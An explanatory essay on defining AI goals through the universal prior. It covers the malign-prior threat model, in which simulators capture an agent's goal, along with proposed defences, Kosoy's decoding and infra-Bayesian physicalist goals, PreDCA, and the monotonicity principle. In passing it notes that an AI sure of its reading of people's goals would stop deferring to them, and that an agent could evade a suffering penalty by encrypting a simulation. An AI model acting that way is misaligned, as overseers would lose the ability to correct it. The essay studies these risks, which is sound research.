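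Even if the simulators can do all this, they may have better uses for their computers. The prior doesn't penalize programs for running time, but the simulators still have to supply the computing power in their own world. Xu replies that the search takes a fairly fixed amount of computation, which they can spread over many target worlds, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Christiano pointed out in the debate with Cohen that a civilization could also decide at random, making the attempt with a probability of 1%, which lowers its program's weight by only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that a sensible agent would not gamble like this, since it could never find out whether it had guessed the right output.

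Wyeth lists further requirements. The simulators have to care a great deal about influencing other mathematical worlds, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. Life also has to evolve fairly quickly, a point he credits to Demski, because specifying a very late time may take many bits.

Simulators with different aims might also cancel out one another's influence. But Xu thinks one very simple world could dominate, since a program's weight in the prior falls exponentially with its length. And if a hundred worlds were equally influential, each could act with 1% probability and so control the result about one time in a hundred.

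### Which goals the simulators can capture

These estimates matter more for some goals than for others. If the goal is to maximise m(A), or any other weighted sum of string probabilities, whatever the simulators print adds a constant to the sum. The simulators can make A a trillion times more probable without changing how the agent ranks its options.

The simulators can get around this by making their output depend on the agent. Our world must be computable to count toward m(A), so they can simulate the agent and print A only if it does what they want. Suppose the agent's best plan on its own adds 2^(−1,040) to m(A), and the simulators control a program of 900 bits. If that program prints A, it adds 2^(−900), which is 2^140 times as much, so the agent should use our world as they ask. It would do this only if it could predict what they would do.

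A commenter under Wyeth's post also described the malign prior as a source of bad trades. An agent that gives too much weight to universes a few bits simpler than its own would trade its whole universe for a small share of a simpler one. Wyeth answered that experience should correct an agent's mistaken belief about which universe it is in. Experience wouldn't correct the weights of Slepnev's agent, because they are part of its goal.

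With the balance goal, which tells the agent to keep m(A) and m(B) close together, the simulators can influence the agent without offering it anything. Suppose that other programs contribute 16/256 to m(A) and 8/256 to m(B), and that the agent can add 1/256 to either. It adds to B, the staple string. If simulators who control a four-bit program use it to print B, the contribution to m(B) rises to 24/256, and the agent adds to A, the paperclip string, instead. Simulators who want more paperclips in our world can therefore get them by printing a description of a staple. They don't need to simulate the agent, but the agent has to know roughly what they print, and they need enough weight to raise m(B) above m(A).

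A goal that conditions on data about a person is the most exposed, because the simulators can take it over completely. Suppose that the intended program has 1,000 bits and the simulators' program has 990, as in the table, and that both reproduce the recording exactly. The odds in favour of the simulators are

2^(−990) / 2^(−1,000) = 2^10 = 1,024,

or about 1,000 to 1. If the definition averages over all programs that fit, the simulators get about 99.9% of the weight shared by these two. If it takes only the shortest program, as in Christiano's construction, they get everything, and a lead of one bit would have been enough. Under a measure like the one suggested for QACI, which divides a program's weight by four for each extra bit, a lead of 10 bits gives odds of about a million to 1.

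A longer recording does not help, since the simulators can copy that too. A predictor gets new evidence after a false prediction, but here the recording ends before the first new question, so no later evidence can count against the simulators. Wyeth argues that the simulators' hypothesis loses probability as time passes without interference, which gives little protection here for the same reason. He also notes that their program has to specify when they interfere, but the end of the recording is easy to specify.

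Christiano suggested that if humanity were desperate enough, it could use the universal prior to construct a utility function to control the whole future. Xu expects simulators to care about influencing such an important decision, so the resulting function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. If different civilizations can strike bargains by reasoning about one another, the function might also contain some fraction of human values.

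David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that a more general argument can make the case without the universal prior. That may be true of an agent's beliefs, but the details of the prior matter much more for a goal, because the goal's definition determines whose program counts as the person.

### Removing the simulators' advantage

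The designer could build a measure of importance into the prior to try to give the intended program the same saving as the simulators. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* expresses pessimism about this, because someone would have to get the measure right before having a working method of induction, and reports that Christiano was also pessimistic.

Another possibility is to exclude simulators altogether. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study what kinds of minds simple universes produce, what those minds want and what resources they have. In principle, this knowledge could help build an "atheist prior" that rules out simulation hypotheses, but Kosoy says building one might be very difficult in practice.

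Xu considers using very precise historical data to choose the universal machine at random, so that simulators would need a lot of computation to predict which version of the prior will matter. This may not help much with a goal about a person, because simulators must already reproduce a piece of our history exactly to copy the recording. Reproducing the data that determine the machine may take little more computation.

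### Counting only what came before the agent

While working out how QACI would find its question and answer files, Leake distinguished accidental errors from hostile ones. In the hostile case, the AI or remote aliens fill as much space as they can with fake questions and answers, and make them as easy as possible to locate. Leake proposed also locating the first instance of the AI, and counting only questions and answers recorded before it.

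This rule is a good defence against the agent itself. Suppose the real question file has a weight of 2^(−500) and the agent could later build a fake with a weight of 2^(−400). The fake would normally outweigh the original by a factor of 2^100, but the rule gives the fake no weight because the agent can only build it after the agent exists.

Simulators in another world can get around the rule by faking a question, then an answer, then a copy of the AI, in the order the rule requires. "Before" orders events within a single history, so the designer can't use it to determine which of two histories is real. The rule also requires the formula to locate the AI, which gives the simulators one more thing to imitate.

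The formula Leake and Persson later published relies on distinctive observations and signed answers instead of locating the AI's code. A signature can stop a forger who lacks the secret key, but simulators who compute our history in enough detail can read the key from the computer that stores it.

### Charging for running time

The malign-prior argument depends on the universal prior not penalizing programs for long running times. Schmidhuber (2002) had objected to this feature for a different reason. The prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which he thought did not match our intuitive notion of simplicity. He proposed the speed prior, which is based on the fastest way of computing the data. As Xu describes it, the speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so the program's weight halves each time its running time doubles.

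This could reverse the result of the capture example. Suppose that the intended program takes 2^600 steps to compute our history, and that the simulators' program takes 2^620 because it has to compute their world and then ours inside it. The penalized length is 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 bits for the intended program and 990 + 620 = 1,610 bits for the simulators' program, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the intended program.

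But the simulators don't have to compute our world in full. Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* proposes a design for a safe agent, which originally used a speed prior. In the discussion of that design, Christiano pointed out that simulated aliens could convert a simple model of the world into a fast approximation. If this reduced their total running time to 2^560 steps, their penalized length would be 1,550 bits, and they would lead by 50 bits.

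Cohen answered that the approximation would run faster without aliens to choose it. That is true, but a program without aliens has to contain the approximation or some way of finding it. If this adds more bits to the program's length than the aliens' history adds to the logarithm of the running time, the program with aliens still gets more weight in the prior. According to Xu, Evan Hubinger has argued that even very fast programs may be malign, because the quickest way to solve a problem can be a short search that stops at a slow solution, and a slow solution can include computation that serves other aims.

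A penalty on running time also lowers the prior probability of the real world. A commenter under Wyeth's post noted that a strict time limit would usually exclude our own universe, because its physics takes so much computation. A designer might welcome this if it led to a program that modelled only the person. *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests this might be possible, since predicting someone in a box shouldn't require thinking about aliens, but does not expect the speed prior itself to achieve it. The penalty is probably far too small. If a model of one brain takes 10^12 bits, and a program that computes the whole universe for 2^600 steps has a penalized length of 1,600 bits, computing the universe is still by far the shorter way to describe the person, even with the penalty.

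## Valuing decodings or computations instead of strings

Every goal so far has used a string, which either described a paperclip or came from recording a person. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has twice tried to define goals directly in terms of the valued thing, without assuming the physics is known. Her 2015 proposal scores histories of a familiar model, such as the Game of Life, wherever a short program can decode them from a physical world. The theory she and Alexander Appel published in 2021 scores the computations that a world runs.

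### A goal stated in the Game of Life

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (Kosoy, 2015) starts with an agent that lives inside the Game of Life and wants gliders. The agent counts the gliders in the region it can affect at each time step t, multiplies that count by β^t, and adds up the results. The constant β is between 0 and 1, so later gliders count for less and the total stays finite.

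She then releases the agent from Life. A possible world becomes an infinite sequence of bits, and the designer fixes an encoding f that pairs each sequence with one conceivable history of the grid, including histories that break Life's rules. To score a sequence x, the goal decodes it with f, counts only the gliders in cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't. In outline,

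U(x) = Σt β^t × (gliders at step t − c × rule-breaking cells at step t),

where c is a positive constant. The agent maximises the expected value of U(x) when a random program writes x. The probabilities here come from Solomonoff's M, not from m, so a program can count without ever halting.

The formula mentions only one encoding, but the expectation in effect covers every way of decoding a world. Suppose a program P computes our physics, and a converter d extracts something from P's output and rewrites it in the format f. The two together form a program of |P| + |d| bits, so they contribute

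2^(−|P| − |d|) × U(d(P)).

For a given physics, each decoding d therefore gets a weight of about 2^(−K(d)). Kosoy finds this slightly reminiscent of the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which scattered events make up a mind if they can be ordered so as to form one.

Suppose the physics takes 1,000 bits to specify and there are two decodings. One uses a 300-bit converter that reads a Life game on a laptop, and the other uses a 310-bit converter that reads a museum floor whose black and white tiles follow Life's rules. The agent has time to work on either the laptop or the floor, but not both.

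| Plan | Laptop score | Floor score | Expected utility, in units of 2^(−1,310) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the laptop | 10 | 0 | 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 |
| Work on the floor | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A laptop glider is worth 1,024 floor gliders, but the agent still chooses the floor because it can make far more gliders there. The scoring also penalizes small errors less than m(A) does, since m(A) counts only programs that print exactly A. If a cosmic ray flips one cell on the laptop, the history breaks the rules in a few places and the agent's score drops slightly.

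One commenter suspected that the hard part, finding gliders in physics, had been moved into f. Kosoy answered that f only fixes a format, and that the sum over programs includes the converters into that format. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a detector for unknown physics, but the agent still has to work out which converters are short, as Slepnev's agent does with read-out rules.

The designer has to write the familiar model, which is easy when the model describes Life and very hard when it describes people. Kosoy thinks human preferences refer to an innate model made up mostly of people and their emotions and interactions, but nobody has written such a model down. An agent with a goal built on that model would care about both biological humans and emulated brains, because both decode into it.

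### Can a perverse encoding take over?

The choice of f looks arbitrary. Kosoy compares three encodings, which store a row of four cells (dead, alive, alive, dead) as follows:

| Encoding | Stored bits |
|---|---|
| 1 means alive | 0110 |
| 0 means alive | 1001 |
| A cell is alive if the number of 1s so far is odd | 0101 |

If converting one encoding into another takes K bits, switching between them changes the probability of any history by a factor of at most about 2^K. Kosoy concluded that the choice of encoding matters only marginally. A commenter replied that 2^K is a large factor when it multiplies utilities, and that evidence cannot correct utilities the way it corrects predictions.

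Kosoy then argued that f pairs histories and sequences one to one, so it cannot create or destroy information. Some programs will produce gliders under any encoding, and an agent inside Life affects the number of gliders in much the same way under all three. The commenter responded with an encoding designed to make the agent follow a silly rule, such as "press the red button whenever the light is green". This f assigns high-probability sequences to the histories in which obeying the rule turns out well, and low-probability sequences to the rest. The agent rarely knows enough about its world to exclude the favoured histories, so it obeys. Such an f need not be much longer than the rule.

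Kosoy agreed that this was possible, but argued that a designer could do the same by choosing a perverse universal machine, which would take about as many bits. The encoding therefore adds no new kind of arbitrariness.

That is correct, but neither the bound on encodings nor the bound on machines preserves the ranking of the agent's options. If action A is worth 3 under the ordinary encoding and action B is worth 2, the bound on encodings allows a 20-bit twist to make A worth three millionths and B worth two million.

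Kosoy was willing to treat the machine as part of the agent's values. On this view, only the product of utility and probability is meaningful, so changing the machine changes the goal. She noted that places that are easy to specify still get a bonus, as long as the utility function is computable. Another commenter saw no reason to care more about a moment because its date has a short description. Kosoy answered that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance in a vast universe, would dominate the goal. The commenter agreed that some penalty was needed, but not that it should be this one.

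The bonus also weakens the discount on the future. With β = 0.9, a glider at step 1,000 has a weight of about 2^(−152). But another program can compute the same world and start its output at step 1,000, where the discount starts over. If that takes 20 extra bits, this program gives the glider a weight of 2^(−20). This makes it difficult for a designer to use β to make an agent ignore the distant future.

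### Endless waiting and uncomputable worlds

Kosoy assumes that U is bounded so that the expectation exists, and this also avoids the infinities that de Blanc found. She adds a condition to deal with procrastination. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. The agent can always put off pressing without losing anything, so it may never press. Kosoy attributes this problem to the utility function. Histories in which the agent presses at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on look more and more like the history in which it never presses, yet each is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0. She requires that utility never drop in this way at the limit.

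The condition excludes the preference about a button that Demski wanted a theory of value to allow, but it permits an extra reward for living forever. In Kosoy's example, T years of life have utility 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and endless life has utility 2.

A commenter raised Dai's old objection that a sum over programs ignores uncomputable worlds. Kosoy responded by imagining an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle. People could check its answers only against what they can prove, so Kosoy argued that a simpler explanation would be that it searches for proofs. The commenter replied that the artifact might also give reasonable answers where no proof exists.

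Kosoy then offered a mathematical argument. Suppose a program reads any infinite sequence bit by bit and keeps updating its confidence that the sequence is x. If the confidence tends to 1 for x and to 0 for every other sequence, then x is computable. This is because after some step the confidence stays above one half for x and for no other sequence. A second program can therefore find x by discarding each possible beginning once the confidence has fallen to one half or below, after that step, on all its continuations. So no test of this kind could single out the answers of a true halting oracle, which are not computable. This shows a limit on what an agent can confirm, but the commenter was worried about what a designer should assume, and wanted much stronger arguments before building the assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

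The same commenter asked why the goal should count only a program's output, not the computation inside it. Counting only output is a serious problem for the proposal because a disk holding a recording of gliders decodes into Life just as well as a computer running Life. The agent can work out the positions of a fleet of parallel gliders and write them to disks without running the game. If the goal were about people, recordings of happy lives would count as much as the lives themselves.

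### A belief about physics and mathematics together

The 2021 theory moves value from outputs to computations. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, as a response to non-realizability. A learning agent usually assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the true environment exactly, which can't be so for an agent smaller than its world. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss in the worst case across the set. (Loss is utility with the sign reversed.)

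Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object to the read-out rules that connect an ordinary agent's hypotheses to its observations. They suspect that such a rule takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics. It also gives some odd hypotheses short descriptions. "If every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is short when the agent describes the world through its camera, but very long in terms of particles, because a camera is complicated to describe that way.

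In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world, described in whatever terms suit the physics, and the outputs of a finite list of programs. Only one set of outputs is correct, but the agent lacks the computing power to find it, so it treats many sets as possible. The hypothesis can connect physical states to program outputs, for example by linking the state of a pocket calculator to the product of 7 and 9.

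The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the world runs. Roughly, a world runs a program if its physical state would have to be different for the program to have a different output. Take two programs, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and an agent that knows neither output. Here are four possible worlds:

| World | What the agent would see | Outputs (P, Q) that fit | Programs that run |
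|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp shows P's output | Lamp on | (1, 0) or (1, 1) | P |
| A lamp shows Q's output | Lamp on | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | Q |
| Two lamps show both outputs | Both on | (1, 1) | P and Q |
| A lamp is always on | Lamp on | All four pairs | Neither |

In the first world, the physics determines P's output, because every pair that fits has the same output for P, but it doesn't determine Q's. Formally, the transform considers triples of the true outputs, a set of outputs that fit the physics, and the physical state. It allows a triple only if the hypothesis would still permit the result of replacing the true outputs with any others in the set.

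Dependence can be partial. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two cases overlap by 0.3, because the lamp is on in both with probability 0.2 and off in both with probability 0.1. The transform gives a probability of at most 0.3 that P is not running.

Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, summarizes the underlying view as holding that something exists if the universe runs the right computation, anywhere and in any way. For example, a world runs the computation 7 × 9 if anyone in it has worked out the product on a calculator or in their head, or has arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Rough knowledge about a computation doesn't require running it. Someone can predict that a person would dislike a certain experience without running the computation that is the person having it.

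Ordinary probabilities would not work here, because an agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no other output to compare with, so the transform would count 2 + 2 as running everywhere. The agent has to leave the outputs open, without even assigning them probabilities.

This reliance on the agent's beliefs raises the question of whether there is a fact about which computations a world runs. If a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as settled by physics, which seems to make what exists depend on the observer. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it learns the fact, the world does reflect it. They present this as a suggestion and call for a formal theory.

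### From gliders to agents

The agent's loss depends on which programs run and what they output. For a goal about gliders in the Game of Life, the designer supplies the program that updates a patch of the grid. A Life history counts to the extent that the world runs the updates that produce it, whether on silicon, on tiles or in some unknown physics. Kosoy and Appel suggest handling a goal about diamond the same way, replacing Life's rules with a theory of physics. For human values, they think a "theory of people" implicit in our brains could play that role. They did not know how to handle a theory with random laws.

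Their definition for gliders scores the best history that the world runs. If the loss depends only on the number of gliders, and one simulation has 3,000 gliders while another has 5, the one with 5 doesn't affect the loss. An exact copy of a simulation doesn't affect it either, because the loss depends on which computations run and not on how often, so the agent has no reason to fill a planet with copies.

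It also differs from Dai's updateless agent. A policy covers every possible input, including false memories planted in a copy. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible only for its choices after a history that the world really ran, because an agent must be able to trust its memory to learn.

The theory can also measure how well a program pursues a goal. The score depends on what fraction of random policies, drawn from some fixed distribution, do at least as well by that goal as the program does. If the fraction is 1 in 2^20, the program scores 20 bits. Kosoy hopes to use this measure to find agents inside a hypothesis, by first checking which programs run and then looking for goals that those programs pursue unusually well.

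A high score is not enough to identify a goal, because every program scores highly on "do exactly what this program does", one of the absurd readings in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Suppose the detector subtracts the length of the goal from the score. Copying a 10,000-bit policy exactly might score 10,000 bits, but the goal has to contain the policy, so the net score is about zero. A 100-bit goal on which the program scores 500 has a net score of 400. Subtracting the length amounts to assuming that agents are good at pursuing fairly simple goals, which is the sort of extra assumption the theorem shows is needed.

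Kosoy built an alignment proposal on this, called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. For each hypothesis, the AI would:

1. find its precursors
2. discard the hypothesis if any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, since it probably describes a simulation run by someone hostile
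3. identify the humans among those that remain
4. act on a combination of their goals.

A programmer who could have deleted the AI's code is a precursor, and so is a simulator who could have switched off the simulation. Identifying simulators in this way is meant to help exclude the agents behind the malign-prior argument. A person whom the AI creates later is not a precursor, because their existence depends on the AI. The AI therefore can't satisfy its goal by creating people who are easy to please, and if it alters someone, only the earlier version counts. Unlike Christiano's construction and QACI, PreDCA needs no brain recording or question file, because it finds people by their causal role.

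The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that the programmer writes the AI, because supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate. Kosoy suggested also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in which the programmer might not write the AI. She had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need help from neuroscience. She also listed as a weakness that an AI confident in its reading of people's goals would stop deferring to them.

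### Why more computation could never be worse

In the original theory, any set of outputs that fits the physics can be made smaller and still be allowed. In the first world of the table, the set containing (1, 0) and (1, 1) is allowed, but so is the set containing only (1, 1), which means that Q runs too. Kosoy and Appel justify this by saying that a closer look at the world might reveal small details that depend on Q. The transform can therefore show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't.

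This has a strange effect on an agent that minimizes its worst-case loss. Suppose P is a pleasant experience, and the loss is 0 if P runs and 10 if it does not. The agent prefers the worlds that run P, as it should. Now suppose Q is a mind in agony, and the loss is 10 if Q runs and 0 if it does not. Q might be running in any of the four worlds, so the worst-case loss is 10 in all of them, and the agent is indifferent between torturing Q and leaving it alone.

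Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction the monotonicity principle: running more computations can never count as worse. The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never do harm, whatever happens there. For a selfish agent, death is worse than any life. Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle conflicts with what they value. They offer four responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

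- A perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, and the theory needs an extension to describe them.
- The theory is wrong somewhere. A cheap repair is to keep only the largest sets, but this would probably damage the agent's ability to learn.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. People who seem to prefer death may really expect something to follow it.
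- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

A year later Kosoy still regarded this as the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew involved accepting something philosophically strange.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI with this flaw might do little damage in practice. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a future worse than that, but if those are the only options, something has already gone badly wrong. This is not very reassuring, since a designer should want the goal to work in those cases especially. They also give a more ordinary example, in which an AI that has to satisfy several people might make a separate world for each of them and not count it as a loss that Alice's world contains what Bob considers atrocities.

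Ogren's 2025 post removes the restriction with a more careful form of the simple repair, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. A "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the largest sets, plus whatever is needed to keep it consistent. In the table's four worlds, the losses for the mind in agony become 0, 10, 10 and 0, which gives the agent a reason not to run Q.

New information should only eliminate possibilities, but with this repair it can bring back one that the agent had ruled out. For example, an agent might have no idea how a single program that outputs 1 or 2 is related to a world with only one possible state. The agent should then allow that the world might or might not run the program, but the conservative transform rules out that it does. If the hypothesis then narrows to output 1 alone, the transform implies that the program does run.

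Nobody can yet say how much this matters, because the theory still has no account of learning, which Ogren calls its biggest hole. It lacks a proof that a physicalist agent's losses approach those of the best policy as the agent gains experience. Ogren considers such proofs essential for showing that an agent is safe. The post refers readers interested in alignment to a proposal called Physicalist Superimitation.

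### How the three kinds of goal compare

| | String goal | Decoding goal (2015) | Computation goal (2021 and 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer writes | A string and a universal machine | A model, a scoring rule, an encoding and a machine | Programs for the model, a loss and a prior over hypotheses |
| What counts as an instance | Anything a short rule reads as exactly that string | Anything a short program converts into a history of the model | Any physical process that depends on the computation's result |
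| What the machine affects | The value of every copy | The value of every decoding | The weight of each hypothesis |
| Can an outcome be worse than nothing? | Yes, with negative weights | Yes, with negative utilities | Only with the conservative transform |

Each step to the right requires more from the designer. Anyone can type a string, but a decoding goal for people needs a formal model of people. The 2021 theory needs one too, unless something like PreDCA can infer goals from the people themselves, in which case someone has to write the classifier instead.

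The choice of machine does less harm in the 2021 theory. Under a string or decoding goal, a person in a place with a short description can matter a million times as much as one elsewhere, and no evidence changes this. A physicalist hypothesis has no read-out rule, so two people in the same world count equally unless the designer's loss distinguishes them. The choice of machine can still make one hypothesis more probable than another, but experience might correct that belief if someone supplies the missing theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel left open which simplicity prior over such hypotheses is the natural one.

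The difference is largest for goals meant to prevent something. If a designer gives negative weight to a string that describes suffering, the agent could satisfy that goal by deleting descriptions. A decoding goal with negative utility for suffering does somewhat better, because it gives the agent a reason to stop a simulated mind from suffering. But the agent could achieve nearly as much by encrypting the simulation with a random 1,000-bit key and erasing every other trace of the key. Any converter would then need about 1,000 more bits, so the suffering would lose almost all its weight. Under the conservative transform, encryption does not help the agent, because the physical world still depends on what the mind computes.
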